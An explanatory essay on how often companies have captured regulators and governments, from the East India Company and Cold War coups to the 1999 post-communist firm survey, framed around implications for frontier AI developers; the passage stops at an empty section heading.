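# How often companies have captured governments and regulators, and what this implies for frontier AI developers

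## What counts as corporate capture, and how does it differ from ordinary influence?

Corporate capture occurs when a private company turns public power to its own purposes. In mild cases, a trade association persuades a ministry to adopt a weaker safety rule, to the public's detriment. In extreme cases, a company brings down a government, or collects taxes and keeps its own soldiers, as the English East India Company did in Bengal in the eighteenth century. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied the milder forms as "regulatory capture", an idea that George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation made famous. The more serious forms are called "state capture", a term that researchers at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development brought into use around 2000 to describe the former Soviet bloc. Both terms now appear in arguments about frontier AI developers,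 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

People use "capture" and "influence" loosely, so they can't reliably count how often companies have captured governments without first defining what qualifies as a case.

### The two-part test

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence leads a regulator or a rule to serve that industry at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) splits this into two requirements: the policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have produced it. A bad policy that no company pushed for is therefore not capture. If a company successfully pushes for a policy that leaves the public no worse off, that is ordinary influence. Some of this influence is welcome, since companies often understand their technology better than the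 officials who regulate it.

Lobbying alone is therefore weak evidence of capture. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that lobbying is easy to observe but its effect is not. Lobbying influenced a regulator only if the regulator would otherwise have acted differently, and we can't observe what it would have done. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a set of standards, so that they cost the industry billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is still billions worse off than it would be with no regulation. If the original standards would have cost far more than they were worth, the public may have gained from the change too, in which case the lobbying worked without any capture.

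Bad policy alone also proves little about capture, though people cite it more often. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the American offshore oil regulator a rubber stamp for BP and a striking example of capture. The columnist may have been right, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the episode to show how quickly observers move from a disaster to a diagnosis of capture. Coglianese notes that laziness, short-sightedness and incompetence can also produce rules that favour an industry. An essay in ProMarket adds other possible explanations from the economist Andrei Shleifer: ideology, ignorance and the narrow missions that regulators pursue.

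Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof. Whoever alleges capture should

- offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

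Most accusations of capture fail on the last item because the accusers show a benefit or a motive instead of evidence of action. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, and presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the firms may also have stopped because of inertia, because American regulations are generally hard to change, or because the public liked the limits.

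An even more famous document is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter records an interested party's prediction and doesn't show whether the commission went on to behave that way, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

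Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. Counting only proven cases therefore gives a minimum, while including every allegation would mostly measure how often people allege capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the good that a regulation does but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it wholesale. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. The distinction depends only on results, so, as they acknowledge, even a rule that officials wrote purely to please an industry would count as weak capture if it still did the public some net good.

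### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

The early theorists worried about rules that keep rivals out. An established firm obtains a licensing requirement or a cap on the number of competitors, so new firms cannot enter and customers pay more. Economists call the extra income a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, often secured by a favourable rule.

Capture can also weaken or remove rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get a regulation, or its enforcement, made less stringent than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. Their plausible examples include rulings by two federal banking regulators in the 1990s and early 2000s that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. They think most of the capture that has alarmed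 people in recent decades is corrosive, and suggest this is because every firm in an industry can support lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

Whether a rule is strict or lax is therefore weak evidence of capture. In AI policy, most commentators use "regulatory capture" to mean that leading developers want strict licensing to shut out competitors, while the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about rules that are too weak or missing. Large developers could be behind either a strict licensing law or the absence of one, so both accusations have to pass the same two-part test.

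### Whose public interest?

The public interest is the harder half of that test, because people who agree on every fact about a rule can still disagree about whether it harmed the public, and therefore about whether capture took place. Coglianese observes that the American left sees capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while the right sees it in strict laws that burden small businesses and new competitors. In a new field, even the goals of regulation are unsettled. Interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals that AI regulation should achieve for the public, across 17 interviews. Nearly all mentioned preventing harm, but their other goals varied and included innovation, fairness, competitiveness and legal certainty.

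One can define the public interest by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities, or by adding up costs and benefits as welfare economists do. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these and ask only that critics state their standard openly, so that others can challenge it. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Under this definition, capture is a departure from a statute's purpose.

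The statutory yardstick is the most practical of the three for judging an agency, because the agency's instructions are written down. But it cannot detect capture of the legislature that wrote them. If an industry captured the legislature and got the law it wanted, an agency that faithfully carries out that law serves the industry, yet the yardstick would show no capture.

### State capture, influence and administrative corruption

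In state capture, private interests shape a country's basic laws, policies and institutions for their own benefit. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) distinguishes it from influence and administrative corruption. In a hypothetical country drafting its first mining law, a company engages in state capture if it pays members of parliament to word the law so that only it can obtain a licence. An old, well-connected mining firm exercises influence if it gets the same wording without paying anyone, because ministers have dealt with its directors for years. A driver for either firm who bribes a policeman to escape a speeding fine commits administrative corruption, which means paying officials to bend the application of existing rules without changing the rules.

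The size of a bribe doesn't determine whether it counts as state capture. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's 2018 submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, says that a large firm paying a politician a substantial sum for an exemption from a regulation is administrative corruption, because the regulation still applies to everyone else. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) calls shaping the rules different in kind from getting round them, and argues that it may cost society many times more.

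Under the 2000 scheme, then, a private payment separates capture from influence. The same researchers have since loosened this definition. Hellman and Kaufmann told the South African inquiry that state capture can often be legal, because an elite that writes the laws also decides which ways of winning favour they forbid. Their examples include lobbying and campaign finance. The looser definition suits rich democracies better, where a firm with good lobbyists seldom needs a bribe. But under it, the well-connected mining firm in the example would count as a captor if its clause hurt the public, and otherwise as an ordinary participant in politics. A court can establish whether a bribe was paid, but harm to the public is a judgement, so the looser definition brings back the disputes about the public interest.

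The captor also need not be a company. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) describes cases that politicians appear to have led, such as Hungary under Viktor Orbán, and cases in which politicians and businesses are hard to separate. In South Africa, a business family, the Guptas, captured the state with the help of President Jacob Zuma. In Russia, wealthy businessmen captured the privatisation of state property in the 1990s, but after Vladimir Putin took office, he decided which of them would keep benefiting. Corporate capture of a government includes only cases in which the captors are firms or their owners. An index of state capture that also allows for politicians as captors, as Kaufmann's index of 172 countries does, will therefore overstate capture by companies.

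### Four levels

Cases of corporate capture are easiest to compare when sorted by what the company ends up controlling.

1. A single rule. During the drafting of the European Union's AI Act, according to an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, companies tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model would count as advanced. An attempt of this kind is capture if it succeeds and the public loses by it.
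2. An agency. Here the regulator's decisions lean towards the industry year after year. Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now-abolished American agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, comes closest of any American case to meeting their standard of proof. Even there, they write, proof that the airlines' own actions caused the tilt "remains elusive".
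3. A country's lawmaking. Firms obtain the statutes, decrees and court rulings they want across many fields, as Hellman and Kaufmann found in the countries that they classed as "high-capture" after surveying firms in the former Soviet bloc in 1999.
4. The government itself. A company helps to overthrow it, or takes its place through company rule, in which the firm governs territory with its own taxes, courts or soldiers.

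Regulatory capture covers the first two levels, and corporate capture of a government covers the third and fourth, with the fourth being the most extreme. A single bent rule is a borderline case, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as happening "consistently or repeatedly". Coglianese notes that there is no accepted threshold for how much bias counts as capture, or even an accepted unit for measuring it. At the fourth level there is less dispute about the public interest, since everyone can agree that a government fell, and the argument is about whether a company had much to do with it.

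### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened among a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. It serves as a starting estimate before anyone considers what is special about the case at hand. *Beware the ‘Inside View’*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gives the standard illustration. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. After a year of work, the members privately estimated how long the rest would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight more years, and nobody ever used the book. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the base-rate forecast a fluke.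 A well-chosen reference class only gives a roughly correct estimate, which the details of the case can then adjust.

The choice of reference class matters because the same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class, as the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand large companies existed throughout a century and ten of them helped to overthrow governments. The rate is then 1 percent per company, or one in ten thousand per company per year. Now suppose that only fifty of the thousand had big investments in countries with weak governments, and that all ten were among the fifty. The rate for companies of that sort is 20 percent over the century. All three figures are correct. We can't determine by arithmetic which one applies to an AI developer, because that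 depends on which of those companies it resembles.

The frequency of capture also means something different at each level, because the denominator changes. For single rules, the denominator is every rule that companies tried to shape, an enormous number that nobody has listed. There are far fewer agencies, but judging whether one has been captured takes a long study and an argument about the public interest. For lawmaking, the natural unit is a country over some span of years, and surveys of firms can supply a figure. Overthrown governments are few and conspicuous enough for historians to list, but it is hard to list the companies that had the means to overthrow one and never tried.

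## How often have companies ruled territory or helped to overthrow a government?

Companies have governed territory more than a dozen times, almost always under a charter from a European state. They have helped to bring down governments less often, and in most of these cases historians disagree about how much the company mattered.

### The English East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it was mainly a trader with fortified posts on the Indian coast. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, seized its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a company officer, retook the town with the help of Royal Navy ships, then plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive's force of about 3,000 men, most of them Indian soldiers, met an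 army many times larger. Mir Jafar's troops stood aside, the nawab fled, and the company made Mir Jafar nawab.

For the next few years the company controlled Bengal through nawabs whom it installed and removed. In 1764, at Buxar, it defeated the combined forces of a nawab who had turned against it, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh, and the Mughal emperor, who was the nominal sovereign of much of India. Under the Treaty of Allahabad in August 1765, the emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two adjoining provinces in return for a yearly tribute. The company now had a government's income, which it used to pay for a larger army.

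The East India Company also had political support in London. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that its managers had spent tens of thousands of pounds on bribes while seeking a new charter. After Plassey, company officers came home rich and some bought seats in the House of Commons, where other members held company shares. The Treasury also had a financial interest in the company, which paid it £400,000 a year from 1767.

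The company lost its independence when it ran out of money. By 1772, after a famine in Bengal and years of military spending, it needed a government loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about governing India. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed handing the company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill. King George III let the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy, the Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government.

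The next prime minister, William Pitt, passed a milder act in 1784. The company kept its trade and most of its appointments, but a Board of Control of up to six privy counsellors supervised its political and military decisions. The company had governed Bengal without close supervision for less than twenty years. Most of its conquests came later, including Mysore in 1799, the Maratha lands in 1818 and the Punjab in 1849, so the company was at its largest while under the British government's direction. Parliament took away its remaining trade in 1833. After much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred its territory, by then about 1.9 million square kilometres, to the Crown.

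### How many other companies ruled territory?

Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire* calls such firms company-states, a term the reviewer for Connections traces to the historian Philip Stern. Rulers gave them a corporation's structure and sovereign powers to fight wars and conduct diplomacy. Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire* says the book presents company-states as "the rule and not the exception" in early modern European expansion, and as often weak and dependent on adapting to local powers. According to the review in Asian Review of Books, Phillips and Sharman think only two were even remotely successful, and that both eventually succumbed to their internal contradictions.

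The Dutch East India Company, chartered in 1602, had the power to make treaties, build forts and wage war. It conquered the Banda Islands in 1621 to control the nutmeg trade, killing or enslaving most of the inhabitants, and it later dominated Java. Debt, corruption and a war with Britain in the 1780s ruined it. The Dutch state took over its affairs in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799.

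Cecil Rhodes, the founder of the British South Africa Company, obtained a royal charter for it in 1889, and over the next few years its police and settlers conquered most of what is now Zimbabwe. In December 1895 one of the company's administrators, Leander Starr Jameson, led about 500 armed men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic, to support a planned uprising. The uprising failed, and Boer forces captured the raiders within days. Rhodes had to resign as prime minister of the neighbouring Cape Colony, and Britain took control of the company's armed forces. Company rule ended in 1923 in Southern Rhodesia and in 1924 in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia.

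Before the 1880s, the Dutch West India Company, the Hudson's Bay Company in Canada and the Russian-American Company in Alaska also governed territory. From the 1880s, European governments chartered companies to rule North Borneo, the lower Niger, British East Africa, German East Africa, German New Guinea and two parts of Mozambique. With the three companies described above, this incomplete list comes to thirteen. None of the thirteen kept its territory. Rival powers conquered some of it, and the companies' home states took over or sold the rest.

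### Sam Zemurray and Honduras, 1911

In 1910 Honduras owed foreign creditors far more than it could pay. President Miguel Dávila negotiated a rescue with New York bankers led by J. P. Morgan. According to Country Studies, the deal would give the bankers control of the railway and the United States control of the customs revenue. Sam Zemurray, a banana importer from New Orleans who was buying land in Honduras, depended on exemptions from customs duties and expected to lose them.

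Zemurray backed an exiled former president, Manuel Bonilla. According to the journalist Stephen Kinzer's *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911*, Bonilla and an American mercenary, Lee Christmas, slipped out of New Orleans after the agents watching them had left their posts. Zemurray's yacht carried them to an island where he had hidden rifles and ammunition, and they sailed for Honduras in the *Hornet*, a surplus navy ship bought for the purpose.

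Zemurray was working against his own government, which wanted the bankers' deal. An American cruiser, the *Tacoma*, seized the *Hornet* and put its crew ashore, according to the press report *Can't Fool with Americans* in Utah Digital Newspapers. The U.S. State Department's *Extract from the minutes of the peace conference held at Puerto Cortes* records that delegates from both sides then met aboard the *Tacoma* on 21 February 1911 to negotiate a settlement. The American mediator chose an interim president, Dávila resigned, and Bonilla won the next election. The U.S. government dropped its indictment of Bonilla but, as the State Department told the American minister to Honduras, kept its indictments of the American citizens linked to the *Hornet*.

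Zemurray came closer than any other businessman in the twentieth-century cases to overthrowing a government on his own. Bonilla could hardly have invaded when he did without Zemurray's arms and money. But Dávila was already weak, since the Honduran congress had rejected his treaty with the bankers by 33 votes to 5, and an American official chose Dávila's immediate successor.

### United Fruit and Guatemala, 1954

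Zemurray later sold his company to its larger rival, United Fruit, which he went on to run. By the early 1950s United Fruit owned more than 550,000 acres in Guatemala, according to The Wire's *Before Venezuela's Oil, There Were Guatemala's Bananas*. President Jacobo Arbenz began a land reform in 1952 and took some of this land. He offered $600,000 for it, based on the low values the company had declared to avoid tax (The Foreign Service Journal, 2004). The company protested and paid publicists to spread stories in the American press about a communist threat in Guatemala.

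The US government and Guatemalans provided the military force. On 17 June 1954 Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras with several hundred men whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had equipped. Unmarked planes strafed the capital, and radio stations broadcast rumours that the government was collapsing. The invasion went badly at first, but the Guatemalan army refused to fight the invaders, and Arbenz resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas later returned the company's land.

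Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argued in their 1982 book *Bitter Fruit* that United Fruit was "decisive", because President Eisenhower's administration would probably have ignored Guatemala if the company had not exaggerated the communist threat. They had plenty of circumstantial evidence. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, the director of the CIA, both owned shares in the company. John Foster Dulles had been a senior partner in its law firm and had helped broker the deal that gave it control of Guatemala's only railway. Two of United Fruit's publicists later boasted that they had planted news stories to persuade Washington to remove Arbenz.

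Historians who worked in the archives have mostly disagreed that United Fruit drove the overthrow of Guatemala's government, according to Stephen Streeter's survey of the debate for History Cooperative. Richard Immerman concluded that American officials mistook a nationalist for a communist and that company lobbying did not drive the decision. Piero Gleijeses found that officials treated the company's troubles as secondary and worried more that the land reform would help communists to organise the peasants. He quotes the former leader of Guatemala's communist party: "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas." Nicholas Cullather, whom the CIA hired to write its own history of the operation, found that the agency, not United Fruit, persuaded the State Department to take Guatemala seriously. CIA officers rejected one candidate to lead the invasion because he was the company's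 lawyer.

Streeter rejects the claim that United Fruit masterminded the coup. His strongest evidence is that, as soon as the operation was over, the administration let the Justice Department go ahead with a long-delayed antitrust suit that weakened the company's monopoly. An administration that had toppled Arbenz as a favour to United Fruit would have had little reason to do that. The suit is weaker evidence that the company's lobbying had no effect, since officials could have been persuaded by its warnings without caring about its profits. United Fruit had not opened its archives when Streeter wrote, and some American records remained secret, but the available evidence best supports the view that the company contributed to the coup but was not decisive. Streeter thinks the invasion would have failed without the CIA, but that Arbenz would probably have fallen anyway, because Guatemalan officers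 had begun plotting against him early in 1954.

### ITT and Chile, 1970 to 1973

International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate, owned Chile's telephone company, which the socialist candidate Salvador Allende planned to bring under Chilean ownership if he won the presidential election of September 1970. *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a US Senate staff report for the Church Committee, gives the fullest official account of what ITT did. John McCone, a former CIA director who sat on ITT's board, called the agency's director at the time. ITT's chairman then met a senior CIA officer and offered money for the campaign of Allende's conservative opponent, Jorge Alessandri. The offer eventually reached $1 million. The CIA refused to handle the money but advised ITT on how to deliver it secretly, and the company passed at least $350,000 to the campaign. Other American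 companies together gave about the same amount. Allende still finished first, with 36.3 percent of the vote to Alessandri's 34.9 percent.

President Nixon then ordered the CIA to keep Allende from taking office, and the agency tried but failed to start a military coup. CIA officials, now the ones seeking help, also asked ITT to join in economic pressure on Chile, but the company did not actively respond. The CIA spent $8 million in Chile between the 1970 election and September 1973, when the Chilean armed forces overthrew Allende. The Church Committee staff found no evidence of direct covert American involvement in that coup, though the United States had tried to provoke one in 1970 and had stayed in contact with officers plotting another.

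ITT wanted Allende gone and funded a candidate to keep him out of office, but the company was not decisive in his fall. The candidate lost, and ITT's known payments were less than a twentieth of what the CIA spent.

### Union Minière and Katanga, 1960 to 1963

The Belgian mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga controlled the mineral wealth of Katanga, a province that supplied nearly half of the Congo's tax revenue, according to *The Secession of Katanga, 1960–1963*. In July 1960, days after the Congo became independent from Belgium, the Katangese politician Moïse Tshombe declared the province a separate state. Union Minière paid its taxes to Tshombe instead of to Patrice Lumumba's Congolese government.

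*The Conclusions of the Enquiry Committee*, the report of the Belgian Parliamentary Committee of Enquiry into Lumumba's murder, states that the secession "would have been impossible without the support of the Union Minière". The diversion of taxes, together with similar losses from South Kasai, another breakaway region, deprived Lumumba's government of nearly all its financial power. The committee also found that the company had tried to finance military or paramilitary groups, and that it controlled schools, hospitals, roads and bridges on its concessions.

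Belgium supplied much of the rest, including a technical mission that helped build Katanga's army and intelligence services. Congolese politicians removed Lumumba from office in September 1960 with Belgian and American encouragement, and he was murdered in Katanga in January 1961. The United States opposed the secession itself, as an American diplomat recalls in ADST's oral history collection *Congo in Crisis* (2015). United Nations troops ended the secession by force in January 1963.

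Contemporaries and scholars have traditionally seen Katanga as a puppet of Western business, according to Retrospect Journal's *Beyond the 'Puppet State'* (2026). Larmer and Kennes (2014) argue in *Rethinking the Katangese secession* that the initiative of Katanga's own leaders mattered at least as much as outside scheming. The Belgian committee's finding is compatible with both views, because Tshombe and his allies may have wanted their own state for their own reasons but been unable to pay for it without the company. Of the four firms, Union Minière has the strongest official finding against it, but that finding concerns financing a secession, and Lumumba's fall had many other causes.

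### Did companies profit from secret coup plans?

Company archives are often closed, so the economists Dube, Kaplan and Naidu looked for evidence in share prices in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011). They studied CIA attempts to change governments that had expropriated a publicly listed multinational, where the planning documents are now public. Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile met these conditions. From the documents, they identified 22 secret decisions, such as a president approving a coup or an agency calling one off.

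They then asked whether the expropriated firms' shares moved when officials made these secret decisions. For each firm, they estimated the abnormal return, the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements do not explain. They also measured the firm's exposure, the value of the assets it had lost divided by its total market value. A firm's expected gain is the estimated effect multiplied by its exposure.

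A firm that had lost everything would have gained an estimated 9.4 percent (standard error 2.7 points) in the four days after a secret authorisation, and 13.4 percent over sixteen days. Most firms had lost much less, so the average firm in the sample gained about 1.6 percent in four days. The estimates differ widely between countries.

| Country | Four-day gain for a fully expropriated firm | Four-day gain for the main firm |
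|---|---|---|
| Congo | 22.7% | Union Minière: 7.6% |
| Guatemala | 16.5% | United Fruit: 2.4% |
| Iran | 7.4% | Anglo-Iranian Oil Company: 2.3% |
| Chile | 1.7%, not statistically significant | |
| Cuba | No gain | |

Cuba may differ because newspapers had already reported the planned invasion, or because investors expected it to fail. Elsewhere, the result is hard to attribute to chance. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 days. After secret decisions to cancel an operation, the shares of a fully expropriated firm fell by 11.7 percent in four days. In the four countries where the government fell, the secret authorisations accounted for about three times as much of the firms' gains as the coups themselves.

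These results show that coups were valuable to the firms and that someone was trading on secret information. They don't show that the firms caused the coups, because leaked news of a coup would raise a firm's share price whether or not the firm had sought one. Dube and colleagues acknowledge this, and they could not identify the traders or tell whether business interests decided American policy. They do record close personal ties between the firms and government officials. The Belgian minister who helped to plan the operation against Lumumba was the nephew of a Union Minière administrator, and Thomas Cabot served at different times as chief executive of United Fruit and as a senior State Department official. In Iran, where the CIA and British intelligence overthrew Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh in 1953, the CIA officer Kermit Roosevelt later alleged that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company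 had proposed the first plan. The British government owned most of that company, so the company's interests are hard to separate from the government's.

Their list of 22 CIA operations (it is a coincidence that there were also 22 secret decisions) gives a rough idea of how often business interests were at stake. Eight of the operations involved planning a coup, and in six of those eight, the target government had expropriated multinational firms. But governments that expropriated foreign firms also tended to be the left-wing governments that Washington feared for strategic reasons, so the overlap doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

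### Weak targets and powerful backers

The table lists the main cases. The British South Africa Company appears twice because it ruled one territory and tried to overthrow the government of another.

| Firm | Target | Years | Force used | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | Bengal, then most of India | 1757–1858 | Its own army, with British troops and ships | Britain supervised it from 1784 and replaced it in 1858 |
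| Dutch East India Company | Java and other Asian territories | 1602–1799 | Its own army and fleet | Financial ruin; the Dutch state took over |
| British South Africa Company | Southern and Northern Rhodesia | 1890–1924 | Its own police and settlers | Britain ended company rule |
| British South Africa Company | Government of the Transvaal | 1895–1896 | About 500 armed men under a company administrator | The raid failed |
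| Sam Zemurray's banana business | Government of Honduras | 1911 | Exiles and mercenaries | The president resigned under US mediation; Zemurray's ally won the next election |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil Company | Government of Iran | 1953 | CIA, British intelligence and Iranian allies | The prime minister fell |
| United Fruit | Government of Guatemala | 1954 | Exiles backed by the CIA; the army refused to fight them | The president resigned; the US later sued the company |
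| Union Minière | Government of the Congo, through Katanga's secession | 1960–1963 | Katangese forces with Belgian help | UN troops ended the secession |
| ITT | Allende's candidacy, then his government | 1970–1973 | Chilean armed forces | The army overthrew Allende |

Most of the targeted governments were weak. The Mughal empire was breaking up when the East India Company took Bengal, Honduras could not pay its debts, and the Congo had been independent for only days when Katanga seceded. Guatemala's army was strong enough to crush the invaders, but its officers would not fight for the president. The exception is Chile, which the Church Committee describes as a literate, urban country with a long democratic tradition. It is also the twentieth-century case in which the company clearly played the smallest part.

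The firms also depended on powerful states. The East India Company had a royal charter and the Royal Navy's help, and the CIA organised the invasion of Guatemala. When firms had little or no such support, they did worse. Jameson's raiders invaded the Transvaal without open British backing and lost within days. Katanga had Belgian support but could not survive once the United Nations attacked. Zemurray is the closest to an exception, since he acted against American policy and still got the president he wanted. But the *Tacoma* had seized his ship, and his candidate took office through a settlement that the United States arranged.

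Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, especially as they are the famous ones. When a firm asks for a coup and is refused, the only record may be a memorandum. In 1964, for instance, American businessmen in Chile offered the US government $1.5 million to stop Allende from winning that year's election. The officials in charge turned them down, and the offer became public only because the Senate investigated. Any rate calculated from the table therefore needs a wide margin of error.

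None of these firms replaced the government of its own strong home state. The East India Company came closest in 1783, when it helped to defeat Fox's bill and the ministry fell. But it was the king who dismissed the ministers, by constitutional means, and within a year the next government had put the company under a Board of Control.

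## How common is it for firms to capture a national government from within?

In half of the post-communist countries covered by a 1999 survey, a substantial share of managers said that the sale of laws and decrees to private interests was affecting their business. No survey of that depth covers the rest of the world. Daniel Kaufmann's State Capture Index covers 172 countries, but it doesn't separate capture by firms from capture by presidents and ruling parties. In each of the best-known cases since 1995 (Russia, South Africa and South Korea), the firms' influence depended heavily on one president and lasted less than ten years.

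### The 1999 survey of firms

In late 1999, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed the managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries of the former Soviet bloc. According to Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, the interviews were face to face, and the sample was random within quotas for size and ownership. It included 125 to 150 firms in most countries, 250 each in Poland and Ukraine, and 550 in Russia.

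The main question for managers was whether other people's private payments to public officials had directly and significantly affected their firm by influencing decisions in parliament, the executive, the criminal courts, the civil courts, the central bank or the political parties. Managers could therefore report that officials were taking bribes without admitting to paying any. For each country, the researchers averaged the shares of firms reporting each kind of payment into a single index, as Kaufmann later described.

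The researchers used a separate question to identify "captor" firms, meaning those whose managers admitted making unofficial payments, at least sometimes, to influence the content of new laws, decrees or regulations.

Hellman and Schankerman (2000), in *Intervention, corruption and capture*, used answers from more than 3,000 of the firms, in 20 countries, to build two narrower measures:

- Pervasiveness = n / N
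- Concentration = 1 − (c / n)

Here N is the number of firms interviewed in a country, n is the number that the sale of parliamentary votes or presidential decrees had significantly affected, and c is the number of captors among those n firms. Suppose 40 of 100 firms say that bought laws affect them, and 10 of the 40 also buy laws. Pervasiveness is then 0.40 and concentration is 0.75. Hellman and Schankerman measured concentration because they expected capture to do the most damage when few firms can buy laws. If every firm can buy them, the purchases may distort the economy less. Countries with higher pervasiveness also tended to have higher concentration.

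| Firms significantly affected by the sale of laws or decrees | Countries |
|---|---|
| More than 30% | Azerbaijan, Moldova, Russia, Ukraine |
| 10% to 30%, high capture | Bulgaria, Croatia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Romania, Slovakia |
| 10% to 30%, low capture | Czech Republic, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Poland |
| Less than 10% | Armenia, Belarus, Hungary, Slovenia, Uzbekistan |

So ten of the 20 countries count as high-capture. That fraction depends on where Hellman and Schankerman drew the line, and they gave no formal threshold. They also called their measures rough, because some firms may have been less willing than others to answer. A score of 30 percent means that three in ten managers felt the effects of bought laws, not that firms bought 30 percent of the laws.

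### Who gained and who paid?

Hellman and Kaufmann reported that captor firms in the high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. In the low-capture countries, captors had few advantages over other firms, so buying laws seems to have helped firms only where officials sold them routinely.

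Other firms did badly. The business sector as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones. Hellman and colleagues put the gap at about ten percentage points over three years. Firms in high-capture countries also invested less, and their property was less secure on average.

Hellman and colleagues found that captors were more often new private firms than the big communist-era firms they were trying to compete with. The older firms tended to have influence already through their ties to the state, so they didn't need to pay for it. New firms with poorly protected property were almost twice as likely to become captors as new firms with better protection. Some of them were in effect buying the legal security that the state should have provided to everyone. Ordinary bribery to get round existing rules brought firms no such benefits.

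All of this evidence comes from interviews with managers, but a study of Russian legislation supports the same conclusion. Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev (2005), whose work Kaufmann summarises, collected regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 that gave particular firms special treatment. They measured how captured a region was by the share of these privileges that went to its five most favoured firms. The favoured firms performed better in the short and long run, while firms without political power suffered. More captured regions had slower growth among small businesses, collected taxes less effectively and spent a smaller share of their public budgets on social programmes.

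### Civil liberties and political competition

Hellman and Kaufmann found less capture in countries with stronger civil liberties, even among countries at the same stage of economic reform. Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points, which is comparable to the difference between Russia and Hungary in 1999.

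Political competition seems to have helped as well, though the evidence is less direct. Hellman found in earlier work that post-communist countries with shorter-lived governments and more frequent changes of leader made more progress in economic reform. He had expected the main resistance from the winners of the first reforms. For example, a firm that had acquired a state monopoly would gain from private ownership but lose from competition under the next reform, so it had a reason to stop reform halfway. Such a firm presumably found it harder to keep control of governments that changed often.

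As Kaufmann acknowledges, the survey shows only that greater liberty is correlated with less capture, not that liberty reduces capture. Firms that have captured a government may weaken the press and the courts, which would produce the same correlation.

Belarus and Uzbekistan were both repressive, yet fewer than 10 percent of their firms reported that bought laws affected them. One likely reason is that the state controlled the firms. Hellman and Schankerman report that 88 percent of managers in Belarus said the government intervened in their prices at least sometimes, compared with 15 percent in Estonia. Some managers may also have been afraid to speak openly. A low score for capture by firms therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a country is well governed. The countries most exposed to capture may be those where the state has loosened its control of business but courts, newspapers and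 elections are still weak.

Capture happens in free countries too. Ismail (2025) lists nine countries associated with capture. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed three of them (Brazil, South Africa and South Korea) as free in 2024 and only one, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as not free. However, a list of well-known allegations is a poor guide to how common capture is, because journalists and judges in free countries are better able to expose it.

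### The State Capture Index

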